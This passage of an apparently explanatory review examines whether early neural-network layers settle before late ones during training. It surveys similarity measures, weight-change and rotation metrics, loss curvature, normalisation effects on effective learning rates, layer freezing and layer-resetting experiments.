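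Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures by matching each layer of a network with the same layer in a copy that started from different random weights. CKA did this much better than the measures derived from CCA. That is a good reason to use CKA to compare networks, but it doesn't show which measure best identifies when a layer has finished learning.

### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Raghu and colleagues applied SVCCA to a convolutional network and a residual network during training on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training with every layer of the finished network, and plotted each layer's similarity to its own final state over time. In both networks, layers closer to the input generally reached their final representations first. They then used this order to save computation by freezing the early layers partway through training.

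The very top layers didn't follow the order, possibly because the labels largely determine what the output layer should produce. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks from different random weights until they fitted the training images almost perfectly, the outputs on those images were nearly identical, but the layers below still differed. An output layer can therefore come close to its final state as soon as the network fits the labels, even if the layers below are still changing.

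Two patterns in the plots come from the architecture. Batch normalisation layers were almost identical to the layers before them, because they mostly rescale activations and rescaling does not affect CCA similarity. In the residual network, many layers resembled much earlier ones, because each block adds its output to its input, so part of a late block's representation is a copy of what the early blocks produced.

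Both papers found the same order in LSTMs as in image networks. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state after each token. Raghu and colleagues trained a stack of LSTM layers to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, and found that lower layers converged faster than upper ones. Morcos and colleagues found the same using projection-weighted CCA on both the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a larger set of Wikipedia articles.

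In a deeper LSTM on WikiText-2, projection-weighted CCA showed clear bottom-up convergence, but the curves looked noticeably different with the unweighted average. Two simpler measures, the cosine and the Euclidean distance between a layer's activations and their final values, also showed early layers converging first, though with more noise. These measures don't account for equivalent mixtures of neurons. The order in these LSTMs is therefore unlikely to be a product of CCA alone, although the size of the gap between layers may be.

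Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, averaged the activations of each unit in AlexNet over the images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They call these averages the unit's response profile. A unit that detects fur, for example, has high values for dogs and cats and low values for vehicles. The profiles in the early layers settled within the first two epochs and changed less and less after that. Profiles in deeper layers settled later, and toward the end of training the changes were increasingly limited to the last layers. This agrees with the pictures that Zeiler and Fergus made at different epochs.

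The network's mistakes changed in a similar order. After one epoch, AlexNet rarely confused natural objects with artefacts, and it learned to separate smaller groups, such as types of animal, later. Using linear probes, Alsallakh and colleagues found that early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the output layer could. So the features that develop first seem to be enough for the distinctions the network learns first.

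Like Zeiler and Fergus, they judged convergence by eye. Averaging over a class also hides some changes. If a unit's activations on two pictures of cats switch from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, its average stays at 2. The average may hide more in early layers, where units respond to edges and colours that occur in most classes.

A layer can also settle into a state that isn't the best possible. Alsallakh and colleagues added extra outputs to the convolutional layers of a modified AlexNet and trained these outputs to recognise groups of classes, starting with three broad groups at the first layer. The top-5 error fell from 19.6% to 13.0%, even though they removed the extra outputs after training. The experiment changed several layers at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better early layers.

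### The head start of early layers

Some of the bottom-up pattern in activations would appear even if all layers learned at the same pace, because learning in one layer also changes the activations of the layers above it. Suppose that, given its final inputs, each of five layers would produce activations with a similarity of 0.9 to their final state, and that these similarities multiply from layer to layer. The first layer would then score 0.9 and the fifth 0.59, even though all five had learned the same amount. The top layers in Raghu and colleagues' networks show that a layer can avoid this effect, but only if its activations don't respond to the changes below it.

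Early layers can also resemble their final state before training starts. The first layer of Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 64 filters, each covering 3×3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. 64 random filters almost certainly include 27 independent ones, and weighted sums of these can reproduce any other filter. Before the ReLU, CCA would therefore give correlations of 1 between the untrained and trained layers, whatever the layer had learned. The ReLU and the 99% cut-off lower this value, but it still may not start near zero. This argument doesn't apply to late layers, because many nonlinear steps separate them from the pixels.

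A simple correction is to ask how much of the initial gap each layer has closed:

(ρ_t − ρ_0) / (1 − ρ_0)

Here ρ_0 is the similarity between the untrained layer and its final state, and ρ_t is the similarity at time t. If an early layer goes from 0.8 to 0.9 and a late layer from 0.2 to 0.6, both have closed half the gap to their final state, although the early layer's higher similarity makes it look far ahead.

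The corrected curves would still reflect changes in the layers below. To isolate what a layer itself has learned, researchers could combine its weights from earlier in training with the fully trained layers below it, then measure how close its activations are to their final values. They can also look at the weights directly.

### How fast the weights change

Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, measured how much each layer's weights changed from one epoch to the next:

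RWC = ‖w_t − w_(t−1)‖₁ / ‖w_(t−1)‖₁

RWC stands for relative weight change, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. In the first training step on the edge filter, three weights rose by 0.05 each. The absolute values of the old weights added up to 6, so the relative change was 0.15 / 6, or 2.5%.

Three convolutional networks were each trained on four datasets for 150 epochs, with five random starts for each combination. The learning rate was constant, so slower change late in training can't be due to a falling learning rate. The table shows which part of each network changed most.

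| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (four blocks) | Block 3 | Block 3 | Blocks 3 and 4 | Block 4 |
| VGG-19 | Middle layers | Middle layers | Middle layers | Middle and late layers |
| AlexNet | Late layers | Late layers | Middle layers | Late layers |

Agrawal and colleagues assume that a layer whose weights change little over many epochs is approaching its optimum. Early layers were never the ones that changed most, so on this assumption their results support bottom-up convergence. But in VGG-19, the late layers changed least on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so by the same reasoning they should have converged first. The researchers instead suggest that the network didn't need its late layers for such simple tasks. That is plausible, given the tunnel effect, but it means they interpret a small change as convergence near the input and as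 lack of use near the output.

A small change can also mean that a layer learns slowly. *On architectural choices in deep learning* (2017) argues that backpropagation changes the weights of lower layers more slowly than those of higher layers. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) mentions work in which early layers stay close to their starting weights while late layers move further, and treats this as one possible interpretation of bottom-up convergence. These observations fit the low values for early layers in most of Agrawal and colleagues' runs, but they don't imply that the early layers finished first.

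Suppose an early layer moves by 0.1% per epoch in the same direction throughout training. A late layer moves by 10% in each of the first five epochs and then jitters around its final position by 0.2% per epoch. After epoch 5, the early layer changes less per epoch, but it is the only one still moving steadily in one direction.

As with activations, it helps to compare each layer with its own starting point. If w_0 are the layer's starting weights and w_T its final weights, the share of the distance that remains at time t is

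‖w_t − w_T‖ / ‖w_0 − w_T‖

This measure doesn't favor layers that move only a short distance. But weights often keep drifting after a network stops improving, so the final weights, and therefore the order in which layers appear to settle, can depend on when training ends.

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) concluded in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* that early layers tend to converge faster than late ones. They call this layer convergence bias and attribute it to the shape of the loss around the early layers' weights. They also report that early layers tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the target function, while late layers usually learn the rapidly varying parts. If this holds generally, spectral bias and bottom-up convergence are connected, because the parts of the function that a network fits first would also be the ones its early layers learn. However, the two layers of the linear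 network with one hidden layer learned each mode together, so this connection isn't inevitable.

### The rotation of each layer's weights

Neither of these distances distinguishes a change in what a filter detects from a change in its overall strength. If every weight of the edge filter doubles, the relative weight change is 100%, although the filter still detects the same edge. In networks with batch normalisation, the next step removes even the difference in strength.

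Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *On layer-level control of DNN training and its impact on generalization*, therefore measured only the direction of each layer's weights. They put all the weights of a layer into one long vector w and computed its cosine distance from the starting vector:

1 − (w_t · w_0) / (‖w_t‖ · ‖w_0‖)

The distance is 0 if the vector still points in its original direction, whatever its length, and 1 if it has turned by 90 degrees. The first training step turned the edge filter by about 1.4 degrees, a distance of 0.0003.

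The researchers trained a 25-layer network on CIFAR-10, a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and an 11-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With stochastic gradient descent, layers rotated at different rates even though all had the same learning rate. This was especially visible on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute the differences to gradients growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers.

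Layca, a training method developed to test whether these differences matter, controls the rotation of each layer directly. At each step, it removes from the gradient descent update the part that would only lengthen or shorten the layer's weight vector. It rescales the rest to the length of the weight vector, multiplies it by the layer's learning rate and adds it to the weights. Finally, it restores the weight vector's original length. With a learning rate of 0.1, each layer turns by 5.7 degrees per step, regardless of the size of its gradient.

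Networks in which early layers rotated faster than late ones did better on test images than networks in which late layers rotated faster. But equal rates gave the best results on all three tasks, with most layers rotating a long way and in step. These networks also outperformed those trained with ordinary gradient descent, by up to about 10 percentage points. So a network can learn well without its layers rotating at different speeds, and the differences that do arise depend partly on the optimiser.

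Layers can also come to learn at more similar speeds on their own. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* analyses effective learning rates, which describe how strongly the nominal learning rate acts on each layer. In its mathematical model of networks with normalisation layers, the ratios between these rates approach 1 at any constant nominal learning rate, even if the layers' gradients start out at very different sizes. An order seen early in training may therefore weaken later, or depend on the learning rate schedule.

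A flat rotation curve shows that a layer has stopped moving away from its starting weights, but not that it has converged. In a space with many dimensions, a weight vector can stay exactly 60 degrees from its starting direction while the filters it represents change completely. To test for convergence, we would also need to measure the angle to the final weights.

### Late layers that take shape early

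Other measurements suggest that some changes begin near the output. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked two quantities for each layer of a small network: the mutual information between its activations and the input, and the mutual information between its activations and the label. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A plot of these two values against each other is called the information plane.

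Their networks went through two phases. In the first, the layers gained information about the label, and the early layers changed first. In the second, much longer phase, the layers lost information about the input, which the researchers called compression. The late layers compressed before the early ones.

*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) replied that the compression came mainly from the activation function and the method of estimating information. The original networks used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate the information, the researchers had divided the range of outputs into bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

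Suppose a tanh neuron receives the inputs 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, each equally often, and the bins are 0.1 wide. As the neuron's weight grows, its outputs move toward 1 and fall into fewer bins:

| Weight | Outputs | Bins used | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24, 0.46, 0.64, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 0.96 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 0.905, 0.995, 1.000, 1.000 | 1 | 0 bits |

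The four outputs in the last row are still different before rounding, so in principle the neuron has lost no information about its input. With a ReLU, the larger weight of 3 would have spread the outputs out to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. Saxe and colleagues found that ReLU networks generally didn't show the compression phase, and that networks could generalise well without it.

Their reply undermines most of the information-plane evidence that layers nearest the output settle first. If larger weights push tanh activations toward −1 or 1, the order in which layers compress may show only which layers get close to those values first. Even real compression wouldn't show that a layer had settled, because a layer can stop losing information and still change its features.

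The tunnel effect is stronger evidence that late layers can take shape early, because it appears in ReLU networks and doesn't depend on bins. In Masarczyk and colleagues' VGG-19, the late layers were limited to about ten directions almost from the start. Their weights also changed less than those of the early layers, which is the opposite of the pattern where early layers stay close to their starting weights. However, the number of directions could have stayed near ten throughout training while the features in those directions kept changing along with the layers below.

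## Why do layers settle at different times?

In many measurements, early layers settle first. The classic view, as Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026) call it in *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, is that they should finish last, because smaller gradients lead to smaller weight updates. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by another set of weights at every layer on its way to the input, so the signal can shrink. If each layer halves it, a layer ten layers below the output receives about a thousandth of the original signal.

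Gradients can also grow toward the input. According to *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks*, in ReLU networks with batch normalisation and no skip connections, they initially grow by about 21% per layer, or a factor of 46 over 20 layers, so early layers begin with an advantage. In residual networks, gradients grow by a roughly constant amount per block instead of a constant factor, so the differences between layers are much smaller.

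*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* notes that an early layer may stop changing because it has reached its best state or because gradients no longer reach it once the loss is small. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) shows that the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 differ only slightly between epochs 13, 42 and 1,000, which is consistent with either explanation.

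### Flat regions and steady gradients

Chen and colleagues argue that early layers settle sooner because of the shape of the loss. They report that these layers end up in flatter minima, where the loss changes slowly as the weights move. This makes the gradients more stable and more predictive, so the layers can train faster. To see the shape of the loss, they change the weights along two random directions and compute the loss on a grid of points.

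A single weight w shows when flatness helps. Suppose its best value is w* and the loss is (h/2)(w − w*)², where h is the curvature. The gradient is h(w − w*), and a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to w* by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and the weight starts at a distance of 1, the result depends on h as follows:

| Curvature h | Gradient before the first step | Gradient after it | Distance left after 10 steps |
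|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 35% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 15 | −7.5 | 0.1% |
| 19 | 19 | −17.1 | 35% |
| 21 | 21 | −23.1 | 259% |

When the curvature is 5, the gradient keeps its sign and each gradient predicts the next one well, but when the curvature is 19, every step overshoots and the gradient keeps reversing. A weight with curvature 5 therefore settles much faster than one with curvature 19. It also settles much faster than one with curvature 1, so lower curvature speeds up learning only when the higher curvature would make steps overshoot.

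Real networks may well be in this situation. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent on the full dataset tends to increase the curvature in the steepest direction until it stays near 2/η, which would be 20 in the example. If the steepest directions lie mostly in the late layers, those layers will overshoot while the early ones move steadily. *Layer-wise Conditioning Analysis in Exploring the Learning Dynamics of DNNs* found that the last linear layer of a very deep residual network was ill-conditioned, meaning it had both very steep and very flat directions. A learning rate low enough for the steep directions is then too low for the flat ones. Adding one batch normalisation layer before the last linear layer improved the network's performance.

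However, the flatter layer doesn't always settle first. In the linear network with one hidden layer, unequal starting weights and very small steps, the first layer covered half its distance sooner than the second, even though it was in the steeper region. The curvature for each weight is the square of the other weight, and at the end of training it was 1.61 for the first layer and 0.62 for the second.

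Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change their flatness without changing the network's function. For example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's divides the curvature for the first by four and multiplies the curvature for the second by four. Comparisons of flatness between layers need to correct for this.

The loss does not simply become steeper with depth, either. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* took two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced groups of layers with the average of both networks' weights. Averaging any single layer did little harm. Averaging all layers raised the loss, and the middle layers caused this rise, not the earliest or latest ones. The experiment measures the loss over a long distance between the networks' weights, so the curvature close to each network's weights could still follow a different pattern. *The Sharpness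 Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* reports that in transformers, steepness also differs between embedding, normalisation, attention and feed-forward components from early in training onward.

### Which frequencies does each layer learn?

If early layers mostly learn the slowly varying components of the target function, as Chen and colleagues report, spectral bias would be another reason they settle first.

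Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example x′ changes the output f for another example x. The kernel is a sum with one term per layer:

κ(x, x′) = Σ_l ⟨∇_l f(x), ∇_l f(x′)⟩

Here ∇_l f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights of layer l, and the brackets multiply two gradients entry by entry and add up the products. Each term measures how quickly training that layer alone would reduce a given error.

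In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient for the output weights contains the activation function σ, while the gradient for the first-layer weights contains its derivative σ′. Differentiation amplifies rapid variation, as when sin(kx) becomes k cos(kx), which is k times as large. The kernel multiplies two gradients, so the factor becomes k². Dandi and Jacot prove that the first layer's contribution at frequency k is at least k² times the second layer's. If the inputs lie on a circle, k is the number of cycles the error completes around it. The first layer then provides at least 50% of the initial progress on an error with one cycle, 80% with two and 90% with three.

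They found the same tendency in ReLU networks with four fully connected layers, trained on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR. The tendency was much weaker in tanh networks. They also trained the layers of a small network one at a time. Training only an early layer removed more of the rapidly varying error, while training only a late layer removed the slowly varying error faster.

*Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020) instead measures the frequency of the function that the rest of the network still has to compute from a layer's activations. In the earlier example, where x is −2 or 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, the correct label changes from cat to dog and back to cat as x increases. After the layer with two ReLU neurons, the label changes only once as the sum of their activations increases, so the later layers have a simpler, more slowly varying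 function left to learn. The paper found this shift toward low frequencies in deeper layers during training.

| Source | What varies slowly or rapidly | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Components of the target function | Slow | Usually rapid |
| Dandi and Jacot | The error that one gradient step reduces, relative to other layers | Rapid | Slow |
| *Deep frequency principle* | The label as a function of the layer's own activations | Rapid | Slow |

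The findings don't strictly contradict one another. Dandi and Jacot's analysis assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values (lazy training), and they note that it doesn't directly explain how networks learn features. At most, it describes the beginning of training. Early layers could start with an advantage on rapidly varying errors but still do most of their learning while the network fits the slowly varying components. Late layers would then be the ones still changing when the network fits the rapidly varying components.

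That reconciliation is only a possibility, and the theorem doesn't support the idea that early layers finish first because they are suited to slow components. Researchers could test this idea by computing every layer's contribution at each frequency throughout a training run in which the features change substantially. Edge detectors, which Dandi and Jacot give as an example, can't settle the question, because the high frequencies in an edge describe how pixels vary within an image, not how the output changes between images.

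### Layers that depend on each other

A late layer can't stay at its best weights while the layers below it are changing, because those changes alter which weights are best. Suppose a network has two weights, a in the early layer and b in the late one, and their product should be 1. If a is 0.5, the best value for b is 2. If a then grows to 1, the best value for b falls to 1.

But the best value for a also depends on b (it is 1/b), so this dependence between the layers doesn't by itself explain why the early layer's weights should settle first. The head start of early layers does account for some of the bottom-up order in activations.

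An explanation of the order in which the weights settle also needs a reason for the early layers to learn faster. *Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights* (2017) analyzes a common, well-performing training setup and claims that it makes the layers learn on separate time scales, with stochastic gradient descent training them from the lowest to the highest. Each layer could then learn from inputs that have almost stopped changing.

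Allen-Zhu and Li argued in 2020 that early layers can't finish entirely on their own. They call the process backward feature correction: while late layers learn, they also improve the features of the early layers. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is

y = x₁ + 0.2 · x₂³

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. An early filter should detect x₁, and a later part of the network should provide the cube of x₂. Before the later part has learned anything, the filter tries to explain the whole output. Since x₂ and its cube are correlated, the best weights for the filter are (1, 0.6) rather than (1, 0), so it points 31 degrees away from its final direction. Once the later part provides half of the cubic term, the second weight falls to 0.3, and once it provides all of it, the weight falls to 0.

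The filter gets close to its final direction early. It reaches a cosine similarity of 0.86 with that direction on its own, but it can't get the rest of the way until the late layers have learned. Whether it appears to settle first depends on how close to its final state it must be to count as settled.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that deep networks can learn certain complicated functions efficiently in this way, when no method that trains one layer after another was known to do so. Their proof covers networks with quadratic activation functions and targets with several levels. Each level must contribute much less to the output than the one below it, so that the network can learn the lower level approximately before it learns the next, but photographs may not have this structure.

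Experiments with local learning, where each layer has its own loss, point to a related problem. *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation* (2024) explains that an update to one layer may not change its output in the way the next layer needs. Ordinary backpropagation avoids this because the error signal reaches early layers through the later ones. Early layers therefore benefit from later ones, but we can't infer from this how long the benefit lasts.

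In the ResNet-18 whose filters barely changed after epoch 13, any later corrections to the first layer must have been small. The network's test error fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern called double descent. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* measured whether layers 5, 9, 13 and 17 relied more on shape or on texture, and only layer 17 showed a clear transition. This is consistent with early layers settling first, but small corrections to many filters could be invisible in pictures of the filters and still matter to the layers above.

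### Normalisation evens out the learning rates

The training recipe also affects how quickly each layer learns. One measure is the effective learning rate, which *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* defines as the size of a layer's gradient divided by the size of its weights:

E = ‖∇W‖ / ‖W‖

Layers can start with very different values. The paper cites a finding that these values differed by a factor of up to about 250 after a single step in AlexNet with batch normalisation.

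Normalisation reduces such differences over time. If a normalisation step follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights doesn't change the output and halves the gradient. The gradient is also at right angles to the weights, since moving along the weights only changes their length. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step with learning rate λ makes the weights longer:

‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + λ² · ‖∇W‖²

A layer with large gradients grows quickly, and this growth lowers its effective learning rate. Suppose an early and a late layer both start with weights of length 1, but the early layer's gradient is ten times as large. With a learning rate of 0.01, the paper's model gives:

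| Step | Early layer's effective rate | Late layer's effective rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.18 | 0.91 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.02 |

The early layer turns fast at first and then slows down much more than the late layer. A plot of weight changes would show the early layer settling first, even if neither layer had learned useful features. The slowdown also makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-tuning* (2018) proves that even when normalised layers keep a constant learning rate, such as 0.3, gradient descent still approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

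A high learning rate can reverse the order in one step. With a learning rate of 1 in the same example, the early layer's effective rate drops from 10 to 0.10, and the late layer's only from 1 to 0.50. The early layer's weight vector is then so long that the layer recovers slowly. The paper proposes avoiding such jumps with a warm-up schedule that chooses the learning rates of the first steps from the current effective rates. By controlling the differences between layers, the researchers trained a previously untrainable 110-layer network without skip connections.

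In the model, a layer's gradient changes only because its weights grow. In real training, gradients also change as the network learns, and some common components, such as biases and max pooling, weaken the effect. The model still shows that researchers can't attribute a bottom-up order to the data or the shape of the loss until they check the effective learning rates.

### Giving the output layer a head start

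Researchers can also set a different learning rate for each layer on purpose. Zeng and colleagues study networks in which the output layer learns faster than all the layers before it, which they call the body. They compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and takes into account how a follower will respond. The body is the leader, and its weights M should minimise

Φ(M) = min_w f(M, w)

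where f is the usual loss and w are the output layer's weights. The best possible solutions are the same as for the usual loss, but the path to them can be easier.

The body gets a much larger gradient once the output layer has adapted to the current features. Suppose the body and the output layer have one weight each, a and b, and the loss is (1 − ab)² + 0.1b². If both weights start at 0.1, the gradient for a is −0.20. If b first moves to 0.91, its best value for this a, the gradient for a becomes −1.65, about eight times as large.

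Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small regression network. They used Chen and colleagues' method to plot the loss around the body's weights. During the first 100 steps, the plot was almost flat with the current output layer, but had a clear slope with the best output layer for each setting of the body. Training was faster when the output layer's learning rate was five times the body's.

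They then tested the idea on two regression datasets, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on four Atari games. Networks whose output layer had a learning rate 3 to 10 times as high as the body's did as well as or better than networks that used either rate throughout. The networks had at most three layers, so the results don't show what would happen in a deep convolutional network or a large transformer.

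The mathematical guarantees are less encouraging than the experiments. Zeng and colleagues' general bound on the remaining error shrinks as k^(−2/5), where k is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 316 times as many steps. The usual bound for a single learning rate, k^(−1/2), needs 100 times as many. Their bound improves to k^(−2/3), or 32 times as many steps, if Φ is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They prove that Φ can have this shape even when the usual loss does not, but acknowledge that this is hard to check for a given problem. They also say that uniform learning rates may be just as good or better in many cases.

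Chen and colleagues attribute faster learning to flatness, while Zeng and colleagues attribute it to steepness. Both can be right, because in the table of curvatures, learning is faster at a curvature of 5 than at 1, where the gradient is too weak, or at 19, where the steps overshoot. Zeng and colleagues describe weak gradients early in training, and Chen and colleagues describe the minima that layers approach.

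An output layer that adapts quickly can still be among the last to reach its final weights. It stays close to the best weights for the current features, but those best weights keep changing as long as the earlier layers do.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results if one part of training is changed. Researchers could train the same network under each condition below, with several random starts. For each layer, they would record the remaining share of the distance to its final weights and its effective learning rate.

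| Change to training | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Use a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps | If overshooting in steep regions delays the late layers, the early layers' lead shrinks |
| Make every layer turn by the same angle per step, as Layca does | If unequal effective learning rates cause the order, the lead disappears |
| Remove the rapidly varying components from the target | If late layers wait for these components, they settle sooner |
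| Train new late layers on top of finished early layers | If changing inputs delay the late layers, they settle sooner |
| Raise the learning rate of an early layer after it has stopped changing | If the layer had lost its gradient before it finished, the loss falls further |

Lowering the learning rate also slows the growth of normalised weights, so it changes the effective learning rates as well as the overshooting. Combining it with equal turning angles across layers would be more informative. If early layers still settled first at equal angles, and reducing the angle for every layer removed their lead, overshooting would be the likely cause. If the lead remained at small angles but disappeared once the late layers received finished inputs, the dependence between layers would explain it better.

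To test backward feature correction, researchers could freeze the late layers at different points in training and let the early layers train until they settle. If the late layers correct the early ones, the early filters should end up closer to their usual final form the longer the late layers trained before being frozen. If the filters end up the same no matter when the late layers are frozen, the early layers didn't need the correction.

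## What happens when a layer is frozen, reset or retrained?

A layer whose activations are 98% similar to their final state may still have something important to learn. The remaining 2% could be noise, or it could be what lets the network tell two breeds of dog apart. Similarity also doesn't show whether the network relies on what the layer learned, because a layer can keep changing without improving accuracy. To find out, researchers stop or undo a layer's training, or move the layer into another network, and measure how accuracy changes.

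### Freezing early layers during training

If early layers finish first, stopping their updates partway through training should do no harm. Raghu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called freeze training and tried it on their convolutional and residual networks. In a convolutional network with L layers, layer l stops learning after a fraction l/L of the training steps. With ten layers, the first learns for 10% of the run and the fifth for half of it. The residual network follows the same schedule block by block.

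Freezing saves computation in the backward pass, because backpropagation can stop at the lowest layer that is still learning. Suppose a network has four layers that need equal amounts of computation, and the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. The layers take part in the backward pass for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of training, or 62.5% on average. This saves 37.5% of the backward pass and 25% of all computation. With very many layers, the total saving approaches a third. It can't go higher on this schedule because freezing doesn't reduce the computation in the forward pass, as *SmartFRZ* (2024) notes.

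Freezing a middle layer would save less computation, since error signals would still have to pass back through it to reach the layers below. *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) therefore freezes a block only after all the blocks before it are frozen.

Raghu and colleagues found that freeze training also improved accuracy on new images when they averaged results over ten runs. They compare it to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer. Early stopping helps when the weights are still changing and further training would make them worse. The improvement therefore shows only that the early layers had learned enough, not that they had converged.

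*Egeria* (2022) found that freezing layers too early lowered a ResNet-56's accuracy by nearly 2%. The freezing rules came from fine-tuning, where the layers have already learned useful features from another task. In the paper's example of ordinary training, learning restarted when the learning rate changed at epochs 100 and 150, so a layer that looks settled at epoch 90 may only have learned as much as the current learning rate allows.

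*FreezeOut* and Raghu and colleagues both proposed freezing layers progressively in 2017. Later methods mostly try to choose better freezing times. Fixed schedules and thresholds need adjusting for each network and dataset, so *SmartFRZ*, for example, records the weights of every layer that is still learning and uses them to decide when to freeze.

Another way to save computation is to store the frozen layers' outputs, which never change for a given image, and skip the forward pass through those layers too. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) tested this on convolutional networks and transformers. The method saved up to 24.4% of the computation and 48.4% of the memory without a considerable loss of accuracy, but compressing the stored outputs slowed training slightly. The method also had to vary the stored feature maps artificially to maintain accuracy,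 presumably because they can't be randomly cropped and flipped as images can.

Freezing layers in order from the input upward may work less well for transformers. *TimelyFreeze* (2026) cites a 2024 observation that, because of residual connections, later layers can stabilise before some middle ones. Some newer methods therefore freeze layers out of order.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) froze one layer of a two-layer transformer for the first 1,000 steps and recorded when the model learned each of several tasks. The results from one training run include these:

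| Task | No freezing (steps) | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 800 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Reversing | 700 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Sorting | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |

If the output layer could learn only after the input layer had learned, freezing the input layer should have delayed addition more than freezing the output layer. In this run, freezing the input layer instead led the model to learn addition 8,000 steps earlier. In a second run with a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, and a six-layer model showed no consistent difference between freezing one and freezing the other. The experiment doesn't support a bottom-up order, but the results vary too much between runs to rule one out.

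### Undoing a layer's training

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from before training, kept the other layers as they were, and measured the test error without retraining. In the terminology of the paper's 2022 version, a layer is robust if the error hardly changes and critical if it rises sharply.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical. Resetting the others to their starting weights had little effect. But giving any of these layers new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

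The difference makes sense because a layer's final weights are its initial weights, W₀, plus the changes made during training. Resetting the layer removes only those changes. New random weights also remove W₀, and the layers above have adapted to the features that W₀ produces. A layer that is robust to resetting therefore still contributes to the network, but it could do so without having been trained.

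How far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't predict whether the layer was critical. Network width and dataset difficulty mattered more. Wider networks had more robust layers, and the same networks were less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which is easier.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, early layers were again critical and late layers robust. A late layer may appear to finish last on similarity curves because its activations approach their final state slowly. Yet the finished network would work almost as well with that layer reset to its starting weights, so much of the slow change in its activations could come from the critical layers below it.

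In residual networks, by contrast, the critical layers were spread throughout the network, often in the first block of each stage, where the feature maps change size and the skip connection can't simply copy its input. Most other blocks were robust even to new random weights, since the skip connection carries most of the signal past them.

### Why a robust layer may still have been needed

Zhang and colleagues also froze all the blocks except the first in each stage from the start of training, or removed those blocks before training. For ResNet-152, this affects 46 of its 50 blocks. The table gives test errors:

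| Network and dataset | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The last column is the same for both networks on each dataset because removing the blocks leaves the same small network. On CIFAR-10, most of ResNet-152's blocks contribute very little. On ImageNet, resetting one block adds only 0.7 percentage points to the network's error on average, but leaving all 46 untrained adds 4 points. So training these blocks was useful, even though resetting any one of them usually adds little error.

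Redundancy is one explanation for why a network can still work after one layer is reset. Suppose two blocks each add 1 to the score for "cat", and the network answers "cat" if the total is above 0.5. If we reset one block, the answer is still "cat", but if we reset both, it isn't. Zhang and colleagues found that individually robust layers were generally not robust when reset together, although they could reset about half the layers at once by choosing them carefully, for example by resetting every other block.

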